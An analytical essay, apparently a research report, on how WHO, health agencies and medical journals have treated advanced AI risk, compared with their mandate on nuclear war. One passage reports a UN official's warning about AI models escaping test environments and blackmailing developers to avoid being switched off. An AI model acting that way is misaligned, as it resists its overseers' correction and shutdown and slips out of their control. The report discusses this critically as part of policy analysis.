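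The 1996 opinion gives WHO some basis for working on AI, even though the court turned down WHO's request by eleven votes to three. The judges accepted that WHO may deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons "or of any other hazardous activity", and may take preventive measures to protect populations if people engage in such an activity. If building advanced AI is a hazardous activity, it is already under way, and WHO need not wait for deaths before studying its effects. Whether it is hazardous is a question of evidence that no court has considered. The opinion would also limit WHO's work on autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command to their health effects, and it leaves WHO no obvious way to ask whether a company or state may lawfully build superintelligence.

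### The editorials and the vote of 2025

Medical journals returned to nuclear war in August 2023, with an editorial that eventually ran in more than 150 of them. Its authors included editors of *The BMJ*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Abbasi and colleagues asked nuclear-armed states and their allies to promise never to use the weapons first, to take them off high alert, and to pledge not to use them in current conflicts. The editors based these requests, which are not medical advice in the ordinary sense, on the medical consequences of nuclear war. They estimated that a war involving 250 weapons could kill 120 million people immediately and put two billion at risk of famine.

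In May 2025, *Ending nuclear weapons, before they end us*, an editorial by Abbasi and colleagues published in 135 journals, urged health professionals to press their governments to restore WHO's mandate. The editorial mentions AI only to say that it must never be able to trigger a launch, as extracts in a post by Neil Pakenham-Walsh (2025) show.

*The WHO Resolution on the Effects of Nuclear War on Public Health* (Haines, Ruff and Zielinski, 2025) describes how the proposal reached the World Health Assembly. All three writers had campaigned for it. IPPNW proposed the resolution in July 2024, and its staff and student volunteers in Geneva lobbied national delegations. The Marshall Islands, Samoa and Vanuatu led the effort with Kazakhstan. Nuclear tests had contaminated parts of the Pacific and Kazakhstan, so several sponsors could speak about the health effects from experience. By the time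 of the debate, the resolution had 34 co-sponsors.

The resolution passed on 26 May 2025, with 86 countries in favour, 14 against and 28 abstaining. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. Russia, North Korea, Britain and France voted against, while China, India, Israel and Pakistan abstained. Health Policy Watch's *US Absence Casts Shadow Over ‘Historic’ World Health Assembly* reported that the United States was absent from the whole meeting. Members of NATO, the American-led military alliance, cast 11 of the 14 votes against, but Australia, Japan and South Korea, which also rely on American protection, voted in favour.

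The opponents questioned WHO's authority and the usefulness of another study, but hardly anyone disputed that nuclear war would be terrible for health. India shared the concern about "catastrophic health consequences", according to the Permanent Mission of India's *Statement by India on “Elimination of Nuclear Weapons”* (2025), but thought that disarmament forums should handle the issue and doubted that another study would add anything. The British delegate, whom Fletcher (2025) quotes in *WHO Mandated to Update of 30-Year-Old Review on Health Impacts*, said that an update could not materially change what everybody already knew about the devastation of nuclear war, and would duplicate other bodies' work when WHO's budget was already under strain.

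The British argument about existing knowledge is weak, because resolving the dispute over soot could change the estimated death toll by billions. The objection about duplication is stronger, because in late 2024 the UN General Assembly had set up a 21-member scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, including its effects on public health. The panel's final report is due in 2027. Supporters replied that WHO would cover health more broadly and work with the panel. The additional funding needed was also small, at an estimated $330,000 over four years.

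The draft of the World Health Assembly's *Effects of nuclear war on public health* (2025) asks the Director-General to update the three old reports, to collect and analyse existing studies, and to report on progress in 2029. It does not ask any state to give up weapons. The Assembly's *Radiation and health* (2026) cites the 2025 resolution as part of WHO's mandate on radiation, so nuclear war again has a recognised place in WHO's work.

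### How far the precedent carries over to AI

The nuclear case shows that a health body can study a danger whose source it doesn't control, and that governments may let it do so even if the source's owners object. Doctors organised first, WHO's reports came later, and the mandate lasted only as long as somebody kept asking for it. IPPNW members helped write the 2023 analysis by Federspiel and colleagues, and some doctors now propose a similar movement for AI. Giving WHO a comparable task on AI would also meet the objection about duplication, because the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025.

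The evidence is much better for nuclear war than for advanced AI. Doctors treated survivors in Hiroshima and Nagasaki and tracked the health of people who lived near test sites. Nobody has observed a nuclear winter, but modellers can start from the number of warheads, the cities they might hit and how much would burn. They have no equivalent starting point for a misaligned AI. A health body could use ordinary epidemic models to estimate the toll of an AI-assisted pandemic, once it had assumed a pathogen. But a WHO report on loss of control of AI, modelled on its 1983 report on nuclear war, would consist largely of scenarios.

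Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in who owns them. States own nuclear weapons and make up the World Health Assembly, so the sponsors of the 2025 resolution could address the owners directly. Private companies build the leading AI models and have no vote in the Assembly. This is partly an advantage, because health law has long dealt with companies that sell dangerous products, and a country can regulate a company on its territory far more easily than it can disarm a rival. The judges' remarks about disarmament would also be a weaker objection to WHO's work on civilian AI. But the tobacco treaty worked through governments, and a treaty on AI would do little without the few countries where the developers are based. The United States is the most important of these, and it did not attend the Assembly in 2025.

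The largest difference is that AI also improves health. Nuclear weapons have no medical use, so IPPNW could call for their abolition without asking patients to give anything up. Health bodies want to use AI, and much of what they have said about it concerns its use in medicine. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly urged countries to use it to spot dangerous side effects of drugs, according to Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*. A doctor who calls for a halt to more capable models has to consider that the halt might delay new treatments.

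Medicines may therefore be a better comparison than warheads. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, caused severe limb malformations in an estimated 10,000 to 12,000 babies. In 1963 the Assembly responded by asking countries to collect reports of serious drug reactions systematically, rather than by trying to abolish sedatives. Such reporting works when harm first appears in a limited number of patients and doctors can withdraw the product. It would come too late for an AI failure that killed millions at once. Drug regulators reduce that problem by requiring trials before a medicine goes on sale, but no health body can require them for a general-purpose AI model.

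## What public health bodies have said and done

Whether public health bodies have ignored advanced AI depends on what counts as attention. The World Health Organization has published long guidance on AI since 2021, so anyone who claims that it has ignored AI altogether is wrong. A fairer test sorts what a body has published into four levels of engagement:

- *No engagement*: the body's documents do not mention AI.
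- *AI as a tool*: the body discusses AI in medicine or public health work, with ordinary risks such as bias, error and loss of privacy.
- *AI as a biological danger*: the body discusses how AI could help people make or release a pathogen.
- *AI as a catastrophic risk in itself*: the body discusses loss of control, or some other way in which advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe.

An official document counts as the position of the body that issued it, while a journal article counts only as the position of its authors, even if they work for a health agency. A document counts as not addressing the subject only if a search of its full text finds nothing about it. General preparation doesn't count as evidence that an agency has considered AI. Stockpiling protective equipment, for example, is useful and protects people against an AI-designed virus, but an agency may do it without having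 thought about AI.

### WHO's guidance on AI and on biology

WHO's first major document on AI, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, came out in June 2021 after two years of consultation with a panel of experts. It sets out six principles, including that people should stay in control of medical decisions and that AI should serve all groups fairly. The risks it covers include biased algorithms, unethical use of health data, and threats to patient safety and computer security. It treats AI as a tool, which is unsurprising for a health agency's report published a year and a half before ChatGPT.

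On 16 May 2023, WHO called for caution with large language models. It feared that hasty use of untested systems would lead health workers into errors, harm patients and erode trust in AI. Federspiel and colleagues had published their warning about AI and human existence a week earlier, and the *Statement on AI Risk* followed two weeks later. WHO was responding to the same new technology, but its concern was patient care.

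In January 2024 WHO issued guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in images and sound as well as text. It made more than 40 recommendations to governments and developers, including that independent third parties audit widely used models after release. AI safety researchers also want independent audits, but before release, to look for dangerous capabilities. An audit after release can find that a model gives some patients worse advice than others, and the developer can then correct it. But it comes too late if the model can help make a pathogen and its developer has already published the weights.

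Even the ordinary work of governing AI in health care is far from finished. In November 2025 WHO's European office reported on a survey answered by 50 of its 53 member states. Only four of the 50 had a national strategy for AI in health, and fewer than one in ten had rules on who is liable when an AI system makes a mistake. A health ministry without liability rules has a decent reason to settle them before it turns to superintelligence.

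A different part of WHO published the *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* in September 2022 to help prevent accidents and misuse in biological research. The framework lists AI among the fields that are converging with the life sciences and changing the risks, so WHO had acknowledged AI as a biological danger two months before ChatGPT appeared. But it did so only briefly, and the framework is mainly for governments, research funders and laboratories, which have little say over how an AI company trains or releases a model.

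Some of WHO's newest work would help in an AI-assisted outbreak, though it isn't about AI. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026) reports that on 12 October 2026 WHO published a five-year plan under which its pandemic intelligence hub is to detect new threats within a day. Fast detection matters whatever the origin of a disease, and probably more if an attacker releases it in several cities at once.

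### What governments agreed about pandemics

Pandemics are the most obvious overlap between AI and public health, so the pandemic texts that governments negotiate are a good place to look for mentions of AI. There have been two since 2025, including the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025. Its subjects include surveillance, laboratory safety and vaccine sharing, all of which would matter in an AI-assisted pandemic. But a general commitment to prepare for pandemics doesn't show whether the negotiators considered AI.

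The Agreement is also not yet in force. Countries can't sign it until they finish an annex under which those that share samples and genetic data would receive some of the resulting vaccines, treatments and tests. According to Global Issues, developing countries are in a standoff over the annex with the United States and some high-income European states. The Assembly is due to return to the annex in May 2027.

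The second text is the United Nations political declaration on pandemic prevention, preparedness and response. The draft that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 28 July has 66 paragraphs and doesn't mention AI. It comes closest when it calls for using "digital health tools" against misinformation and refers to the digital transformation of health systems.

Besides AI, the draft leaves out biological weapons, engineered pathogens and laboratory accidents, and it mentions laboratories only as part of the defence against disease. It discusses diseases that pass from animals to people, weak health systems, poverty, debt and unequal access to medicines. A government that took the draft as a complete account of where pandemics come from would have no reason to consider that someone might cause one, with or without AI.

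Governments had planned to adopt the declaration by consensus on 25 September, but the United States and a few others objected. The General Assembly adopted it on 12 October by 153 votes to 3, with 2 abstentions. Argentina, Israel and the United States voted against. WHO (2026) welcomed the result as a reaffirmation of global solidarity.

Health Policy Watch's *Political Declaration on Pandemics is Modified Ahead of UN Meeting* describes most of the changes made to the text since July as minor, except that negotiators removed a reference to tuberculosis as one of the leading infectious diseases. They also brought the review of progress forward from five years to three. The July draft does not mention AI. None of the reported changes concerns AI, so the adopted declaration probably doesn't mention it either, but this is unconfirmed.

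The public arguments over the draft were about gender equality, sexual and reproductive health, climate change and the unfinished annex. They give no sign that a government with a large AI industry kept AI out. The draft's critics did not ask for AI to be included. Health Policy Watch's *Here is the 'Final Text' of UN Political Declaration on Pandemics* lists the four main gaps that a coalition of campaigners found: too little money, weak veterinary and environmental health services, poor monitoring, and a review that came too late. The same article describes a paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which the economist Joseph Stiglitz and others argue that pandemic preparedness has neglected inequality.

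The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board has gone further than the July draft. WHO and the World Bank set up this independent group in 2018 to judge how ready the world is for health emergencies. In its first report, in 2019, the Board warned that people could now engineer or recreate pathogens in a laboratory. In *The Changing Face of Pandemic Risk* (2024), it added that heavy reliance on digital tools leaves societies more exposed to misinformation, cyberattacks and biosecurity threats. That comes close to treating AI as a biological danger. The Board's job is to point out what governments have neglected, so it can speak more freely than diplomats who need 193 countries to accept every paragraph.

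### Health agencies and their neighbours

In the United States, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI divided the work between the security and health departments. It told the Secretary of Homeland Security to assess how AI might help people make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it told the Secretary of Health and Human Services to set up a task force on the responsible use of AI in health care and public health. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The health department's AI strategy, published that December, is also about using AI, in its operations, research and services.

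The same department does some of the most practical work against engineered pathogens. Its guidance, first published in 2010 and revised in October 2023, asks companies that make synthetic DNA to check both the customer and the sequence ordered. This screening could stop somebody who has obtained a recipe from a chatbot, because they would still need the physical material. The guidance predates such chatbots, though, and applies equally to customers who have never used one.

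Britain divides the work in a similar way. The UK Health Security Agency has studied AI as a tool, testing whether language models can spot outbreaks of food poisoning in online restaurant reviews. The AI Security Institute examines models for dangerous biological and cyber abilities and for signs that people might lose control of them. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also published Britain's guidance on screening synthetic DNA in October 2024. The American government had given that task to its health department.

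As a small exception, at least one scientist at a national health agency has helped with work on AI as a catastrophic risk in itself. Sundaram and Mani thank Virginia Murray of the UK Health Security Agency for support in drafting their review for the UN disaster risk office, which includes "uncontrollable" or "unaligned" AI among the risks commonly called existential. Her help doesn't show what the agency's policy is, or that she agrees with everything in the review.

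The European Medicines Agency published a paper in 2024 on the use of AI throughout the life of a medicine, from discovery to safety monitoring after sale. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission's technology department, handles catastrophic risks from general-purpose models. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for these models lists loss of control and help with biological weapons among the risks developers should assess. The EU therefore has an official document on AI as a catastrophic risk in itself, but it did not come from a health agency.

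The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency, has worked on biosecurity and digital technology separately. Its biosafety and biosecurity plan for 2021 to 2025 aimed to secure laboratories and dangerous pathogens, and the digital health strategy it launched in 2023 is about using technology to improve care. Unless the two are connected, this work does not address AI as a biological danger. South Korea's disease control agency is further along in using AI as a tool. It has used AI to write weekly bulletins as part of its tracking of influenza and COVID-19, according to Oleribe, Uzoaru and colleagues (2026) in *Transforming Public Health Practice with Artificial Intelligence*.

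Governments would look much more attentive to the danger if AI institutes and technology ministries were counted as well as health agencies. That weakens the complaint that nobody is watching. It matters less if the complaint is that these other bodies lack health agencies' knowledge, because an AI institute can test whether a model gives dangerous advice about a virus without knowing how many hospital beds an outbreak would fill.

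### Doctors' associations and journals

Professional associations could say more than governments, but their main statements on AI are also about medical practice. The World Medical Association adopted one in 2019, and the American Medical Association published a set of principles in November 2023. Both prefer the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that the technology assists doctors rather than replacing them. The term is a sensible description of good clinical practice, but it has a drawback as a way of thinking about AI in general, because it implies that a person is in charge and so leaves out loss of control.

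International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War comes closest to an exception because of the 2023 article by Federspiel and colleagues. But the organisation's officers signed the article as individuals, so it is not the organisation's policy.

The most authoritative statement about AI for health agencies is probably *Artificial intelligence in public health* (2025), by Panteli, Adib and colleagues in *The Lancet Public Health*. It sets out an agenda for policymakers and public health institutions, recommending that agencies train their staff in the relevant rules and ethics, give priority to fairness, invest in secure data systems, write clear guidelines and consider AI's environmental impact. The potential benefits it lists include better disease surveillance, research, communication and allocation of resources. The paper treats AI as a tool that institutions will adopt, and its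 agenda covers how to adopt it well.

Oleribe and colleagues also focus on how health departments can use AI responsibly, and their examples show why the ordinary risks deserve attention. A widely used American model underestimated how ill Black patients were because it used past spending on care as a measure of need. Some surveillance systems raised false alarms about outbreaks. Unlike a misaligned superintelligence, these failures have already hurt patients or wasted health workers' time.

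A few public health authors have treated AI as a catastrophic risk in itself. Eight months after Federspiel and colleagues' paper, *PLOS Global Public Health* published *Global health in the age of AI*, an opinion article by Faerron Guzmán (2024) of the University of Maryland, Baltimore. It warns that AI whose aims conflict with human ones could disrupt supply chains, utilities and economies, or involve nuclear weapons. It proposes a global AI treaty that would ban the worst uses, such as autonomous weapons, regulate others, such as mass surveillance, and hold both companies and countries to account. Its best argument is that health professionals have already helped to negotiate a treaty against a powerful industry, tobacco, and few AI researchers have similar experience.

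The article is less careful with evidence. Faerron Guzmán cites a Stanford poll in which a third of AI experts thought misuse of AI could cause a "nuclear-like catastrophe". The figure comes from a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, reported in Stanford's AI Index. Respondents were asked whether decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause such a catastrophe. That is a different danger from misuse and would need a different response from a health body.

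In April 2026 the *International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health* published *Superintelligence*, an editorial by Magnavita (2026), an occupational health specialist at the Catholic University in Rome. Most of the editorial introduces a special issue on new technology in health care, with papers on muscle loss in old age, robots that keep older people company, and the analysis of sleep and exercise. Magnavita then writes that superintelligence could produce new drugs and materials but could also "pursue objectives that are existentially harmful to humanity".

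Magnavita thinks societies have reached a turning point between international coordination to align superintelligence with human interests and a race in which companies and countries ignore safety to get ahead. In the editorial, Magnavita asks AI researchers, technology companies and governments to weigh the risks, and wants citizens to fund technology for the public good through taxes, but gives health agencies no particular task in preventing a catastrophe. This is a common weakness in the few papers of this kind, which express concern without explaining what a public health director should do about it.

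The group of authors is also small. Magnavita cites Armitage's 2025 article on the danger of misuse and misalignment, and Armitage also made the 2026 complaint that public health has left existential risk outside its mainstream. Public health scholars have published several articles on the subject in four years, but these carry much less weight than the journals' joint editorials on climate change and nuclear war.

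"Ignored" is therefore too strong a word for public health's response to AI in general or for public health scholarship, and it is unfair to WHO on biology. It best describes how official health bodies have treated advanced AI as a catastrophic risk in itself. The clearest examples of engagement with that risk come from individual authors and one acknowledged scientist.

### Louder warnings from elsewhere in the United Nations

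Other senior UN officials have been much blunter. On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council in Geneva that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity". New Vision's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief* (2026) quotes him as asking why so little had been done when nearly everyone accepted the need for governance. He said delay helped only the big technology companies, "their owners and enablers". *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), published the same day, reports his view that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over the technology. Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent checks and agreed limits on advanced AI.

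Türk was clearly describing AI itself as a catastrophic risk, but his evidence is mixed. He said AI that escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off is too powerful. Models did go beyond their test environments in 2026 and affected real organisations, but the best-known case of blackmail took place in an experiment with a fictional company. Careless security also contributed heavily to the real incidents, so they are as much a reason to build better test environments as proof that the models had become too powerful.

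Two weeks later the UN's scientific panel on AI warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric, according to the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026). As an example of the talk at the time, the article reports that an engineer who had left Google DeepMind in July suggested it might already be "too late to avoid" humanity's eradication by AI. The panel could advise careful language and still think the danger serious. But a health official who heard Türk and then the panel would have received two rather different signals from the UN in the same month, and might reasonably have waited.

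In a video message on 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned a working group on the Biological Weapons Convention that AI and biotechnology, despite their promise, make it easier to get the means to develop biological weapons. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) quotes him as saying that such weapons could cause a catastrophe from which the world "might never recover". Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* gives the phrase as "never recovers", so the exact wording is uncertain, but both versions describe something close to an existential catastrophe.

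Guterres also said the Convention lacks a permanent body to assess new science, a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation and any way to verify that countries comply. Health agencies could help with the first gap because they already employ people who follow new biological research. On the same day, Euronews' *UN increases its warnings over AI, including biological warfare threat* (2026) reported calls for a UN convention on AI safeguards, which the next Secretary-General would have to deal with.

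It takes far less for an official to give a speech than for an agency to run a programme. Türk could warn about extinction without a vote, and his warning committed no government to anything, so it is not evidence that the human rights office is doing more about AI than WHO is. The speeches do show that the subject is now respectable enough for the head of a UN body to raise in public.

### Why health bodies have said so little

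Health bodies have not published their reasons for leaving the subject alone, so any explanation is an inference from what they and others have done.

WHO's limited mandate explains why it has not tried to regulate advanced AI. It has no power over AI companies, and its legal texts are weakest before an AI system has hurt anyone. But the limited mandate doesn't explain why WHO would not study the danger or talk about it. Its Constitution allows both, and Türk has no power over AI companies either.

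Lack of money is a better explanation, but only a partial one. WHO's budget for 2026 and 2027 is $4.2 billion, about a fifth less than it first proposed, and in the summer of 2026 it was dealing with the second-largest Ebola outbreak in history. The world's yearly shortfall in preparedness funding is $15 billion, according to the July draft of the pandemic declaration. An agency in that position will be reluctant to take on a new subject. But a study would cost little. WHO's new work on nuclear war should cost about $330,000 over four years, and a similar sum for AI would be roughly 1/13,000 of the two-year budget. During an epidemic, the attention of senior staff is probably scarcer than money.

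Member states' wishes matter most for negotiated texts. The pandemic declaration lost its consensus over language that earlier UN documents had used, so diplomats had good reason not to add a new and contentious subject. Countries without an AI industry may also have preferred to use their bargaining power for other goals, such as a fair share of vaccines. These pressures explain much about the declaration but very little about the doctors' associations, which don't need any government's consent.

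Lack of expertise is easier to document. In a search of English-language academic literature up to 2024, Sundaram and Mani found 455 documents on existential risk and 131 on global catastrophic risk in one large database, which is very few for such a broad field. American and British authors contributed to about 65 percent of the work, and African authors to 1.1 percent. Searching only in English exaggerates the imbalance, but Sundaram and Mani also know of no institution in Asia or Africa that works explicitly on these risks, so most health ministries have no specialists nearby to consult.

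The field makes this worse by publishing much of its work in reports, online forums and shared documents. Sundaram and Mani note that a standard systematic review would miss these. Public health bodies base their guidance on systematic reviews whenever they can, to avoid picking studies that suit them. An official who carefully followed the normal procedure could therefore conclude that hardly anybody had studied the problem.

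Some health professionals doubt the risk. Faerron Guzmán recalls a global health colleague who told him in 2023 not to worry, since all the technology did was "predict the next word in a sentence". That fairly describes how developers first train a language model, but it is a poor guide to what the finished model can do. Health agencies have better grounds for scepticism in their own experience. Oleribe and colleagues describe AI models that got the course of COVID-19 so wrong that decision-makers stopped trusting them, and Google Flu Trends, which badly overestimated influenza and was shut down. People who saw these failures may be slow to believe that AI could threaten humanity. But the failures are weak evidence against the risk, because those were narrow forecasting systems with poor data and had little in common with today's agents.

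These explanations account for inaction on loss of control much better than for inaction on biology. An agency that leaves loss of control to an AI institute can cite its mandate, its lack of computer scientists and the disagreement among experts. None of these reasons applies to AI-assisted pandemics. Health agencies have clear authority over outbreaks whatever their origin, they employ virologists, and they don't have to believe in superintelligence to think that a chatbot might help a trained biologist. The July draft most likely omits this risk for a reason that predates AI: the diplomats were writing about diseases that come from animals, and had left deliberate attacks to the people who deal with weapons.

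## Whether public health bodies should take it up, and what they could do

An AI-assisted pandemic would plainly be a health agency's business. It is less clear whether health agencies should also treat advanced AI itself as part of their work. The fullest case for doing so comes from Richard Armitage, a general practitioner and academic at the University of Nottingham. Armitage (2025), in *Artificial general intelligence*, a short article for other GPs, complained that health professionals had paid "almost no regard" to the threat from AGI, although they had the credibility to warn of it. Two longer papers add to the argument, which comes down to five premises:

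1. Public health and Existential Risk Studies have the same aims.
2. The public trusts health professionals.
3. Health professionals are good at communicating risk.
4. They have professional networks all over the world.
5. A coalition modelled on the physicians' movement against nuclear war could use these strengths to make AI safer.

In *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies*, Armitage writes that the two fields share the aims of protecting the health of populations and reducing health inequities. The first aim is common to both, since people in both fields want to prevent mass deaths. The second is harder to find in the study of extinction, because extinction would kill rich and poor alike. Armitage's point applies better to smaller catastrophes, such as a famine or a pandemic with too little vaccine, in which poor people usually die first.

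Armitage credits health professionals with "high public trust", though that trust was higher before COVID-19. Perlis and colleagues found in *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) that the share of American adults with a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals fell from 71.5 percent in April 2020 to 40.1 percent in January 2024. Patients who trust doctors on medical matters may also see no reason to trust them on AI.

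The premises about communication and networks are easier to accept. Health workers explain uncertain dangers every day, and their professional ties cross political borders. American and Soviet doctors worked together against nuclear war, and American and Chinese doctors could try something similar on the risks of AI.

Armitage wants the coalition to study how automation affects mental health, how AI could worsen biological threats and how misinformation changes people's behaviour. The coalition would also explain technical work on AI safety in terms of concrete effects on health, and campaign for regulation. Most of the proposed research concerns misuse and slow social harm. Doctors would mainly pass on what AI researchers told them about loss of control.

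None of the five premises shows that a health body would make much difference, and the case depends on that. Engagement is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* × *e* > *c*,

where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, *L* is the number of people it would kill, *e* is the share of those expected deaths that the health body's work would prevent, and *c* is the number of deaths that the same money and staff could prevent elsewhere.

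If an AI catastrophe that would kill 10 million people has a 1 percent chance of happening, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths. A study costing $330,000, like WHO's new work on nuclear war, would prevent 100 of those expected deaths if it lowered the risk by a thousandth. That is $3,300 per life saved, compared with very roughly $5,000 for bed nets against malaria. If the study lowered the risk by only a ten-thousandth, each life would cost $33,000 to save, and the money would do far more good spent on bed nets. Since nobody knows how much a study would lower the risk, health bodies have good reason to start with measures that are cheap or that would be useful anyway.

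### Whether it would distract from present harms

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues argue in *AI and the falling sky* (2024) that dramatic talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harm AI does now. They point to a preliminary study in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, gave different diagnoses and treatment advice depending on a patient's race or gender. They also see a conflict of interest when the people who profit from AI lead the public debate about its ethics. And they think it is inconsistent to halt AI because of existential risk while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or antibiotic resistance.

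Jecker and colleagues still want health professionals to take existential risk seriously alongside other concerns, an approach they call a "wide-angle lens", and they favour policies that reduce several risks at once. Their disagreement with Armitage is therefore mostly about how much attention AI catastrophe should get. They don't measure the diversion they describe.

Swoboda and colleagues tested the distraction argument by looking for evidence of four supposed effects of talking about existential risk: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, companies that discuss only the future, and politicians who legislate only for the future. They think ChatGPT's success explains the investment better, and they point out that executives dominated policy debates in other industries long before this one. Against the claim about politicians, they cite California's governor,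 who signed several laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. They accept that some trade-offs exist. Removing bias from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, and much of their evidence consists of single examples.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments in 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were from Britain and the rest were from the United States. Some read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read five about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments they also rated how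 likely and how serious those outcomes were.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which people thought more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. One result from the second study pointed towards distraction: people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third study did not replicate it.

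Although they measured opinions only right after one set of headlines, these experiments are good evidence that the public can worry about two things at once. The distraction argument is therefore weak as a claim about public opinion. It is much stronger as a claim about budgets, because a health agency has a fixed number of epidemiologists, and any time they spend on superintelligence reduces the time they have for measles.

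In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) objects to dismissing the danger altogether. He is replying to a *Nature* editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". He argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Price concludes that people who want to set the danger from AI aside carry a heavier burden of proof than those who want to examine it.

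Critics call the extreme version of this reasoning "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger could get your wallet by threatening a harm so enormous that even a minute chance of it outweighs your money. Price answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from minute. That is a fair answer to *Nature*, but it doesn't settle who should examine the danger. Price's principle is that a large *L* can make up for a small *p* in the formula above. But a large *L* can't make up for an *e* of zero, so a health agency with nothing to contribute should leave the work to someone else.

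### Values, money and trust

Some of the sharpest critics of Existential Risk Studies have worked in the field. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) describe its most influential school as "techno-utopian" and attribute three beliefs to it: transhumanism; total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest possible sum of well-being; and strong longtermism, under which effects on the far future often determine what people should do now. They cite a low estimate of 10^16 future people, which assumes that humanity never leaves Earth. On that figure, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion is worth 10,000 lives, so it would take priority over a vaccination campaign that saved 9,000 children alive today.

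Cremer and Kemp cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 percent of whom were men, as a sign of how narrow the support for these values is. They also point out that a fair, sustainable society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. Another concern is that a few very rich donors fund much of the field. One foundation, Open Philanthropy, had given $196 million for work on risks from AI by December 2021.

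Kellis, who introduced the August 2025 issue of the *AMA Journal of Ethics*, goes further and warns that some longtermists work on projects that perpetuate inequality and harmful eugenics. Such ideas have a history in medicine. In the 1950s, the British doctor C. P. Blacker wanted to use eugenics to produce more intelligent people to manage the nuclear rivalry. Kellis urges health care to oppose such ideas outright, but also says there is an urgent need to address threats to humanity.

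A health body can do both, because the possible deaths of people now alive are reason enough to worry about AI, even without longtermism. Cremer and Kemp themselves recommend separating the study of catastrophes from the ethics of humanity's future. A health agency should therefore choose its own questions, such as who would die first and where, and be careful about whose money it accepts.

Public money is scarce. According to BMJ Group's *The US is driving a public health emergency of international concern*, Matthew Herder and colleagues warn that the United States is withdrawing from WHO, cutting funds to fight HIV, malaria and tuberculosis in poor countries, and reducing its commitment to pandemic preparedness. Armitage turned to crowdfunding even to publish his article in *BMJ Global Health*. In Manifund's *Funding APC for BMJ Global Health paper*, he asked for the £1,790 publication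 fee, which neither his department nor his college could pay, and wrote that the accepted article would not appear without it.

Health bodies also have few people who can test an AI model, but they can leave the testing to AI institutes. A more suitable role for them is "honest broker". The 2014 article *Dual-Use Research Debates and Public Health* describes this role for public health in disputes over dangerous biological research. The broker brings scientists, security officials and ethicists together, which requires understanding all of them but not doing their jobs.

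The loss of trust is a more serious danger. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came. The vaccine caused a rare form of paralysis in about one in 100,000 recipients, and critics of vaccination still bring it up. A health agency that wrongly predicted an AI catastrophe could find fewer parents willing to vaccinate their children. But false reassurance damages trust too. In March 2020 WHO told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne, and later had to change its position. An agency can reduce both dangers by stating what it knows and does not know. It could say, for example, that AI models already answer difficult questions about viruses, that nobody has shown they can replace laboratory skill, and that it is preparing in case they can.

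### Precaution when AI also saves lives

Federspiel and colleagues relied on the precautionary principle when they asked health professionals to campaign for safe AI. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, is that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. A weak reading of the principle permits governments to act on uncertain evidence, a stronger one requires them to, and the strongest requires a company to prove that its product is safe before selling it.

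In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the precautionary principle and the human right to life already oblige states to regulate AI as a possible cause of extinction. It helps their case that European courts have applied the principle to public health as well as the environment. But lawyers still dispute its standing outside environmental law. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice declined to hold that the principle reverses the burden of proof.

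The deeper difficulty is that caution can also lead to deaths. In January 2026 Gommers and colleagues published the results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women in *The Lancet*. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5 percent of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, though this could be due to chance, and the trial measured detection rather than deaths. Still, a government that banned such software until somebody had proved all AI safe would risk serious and irreversible damage to women whose cancers the software might have found.

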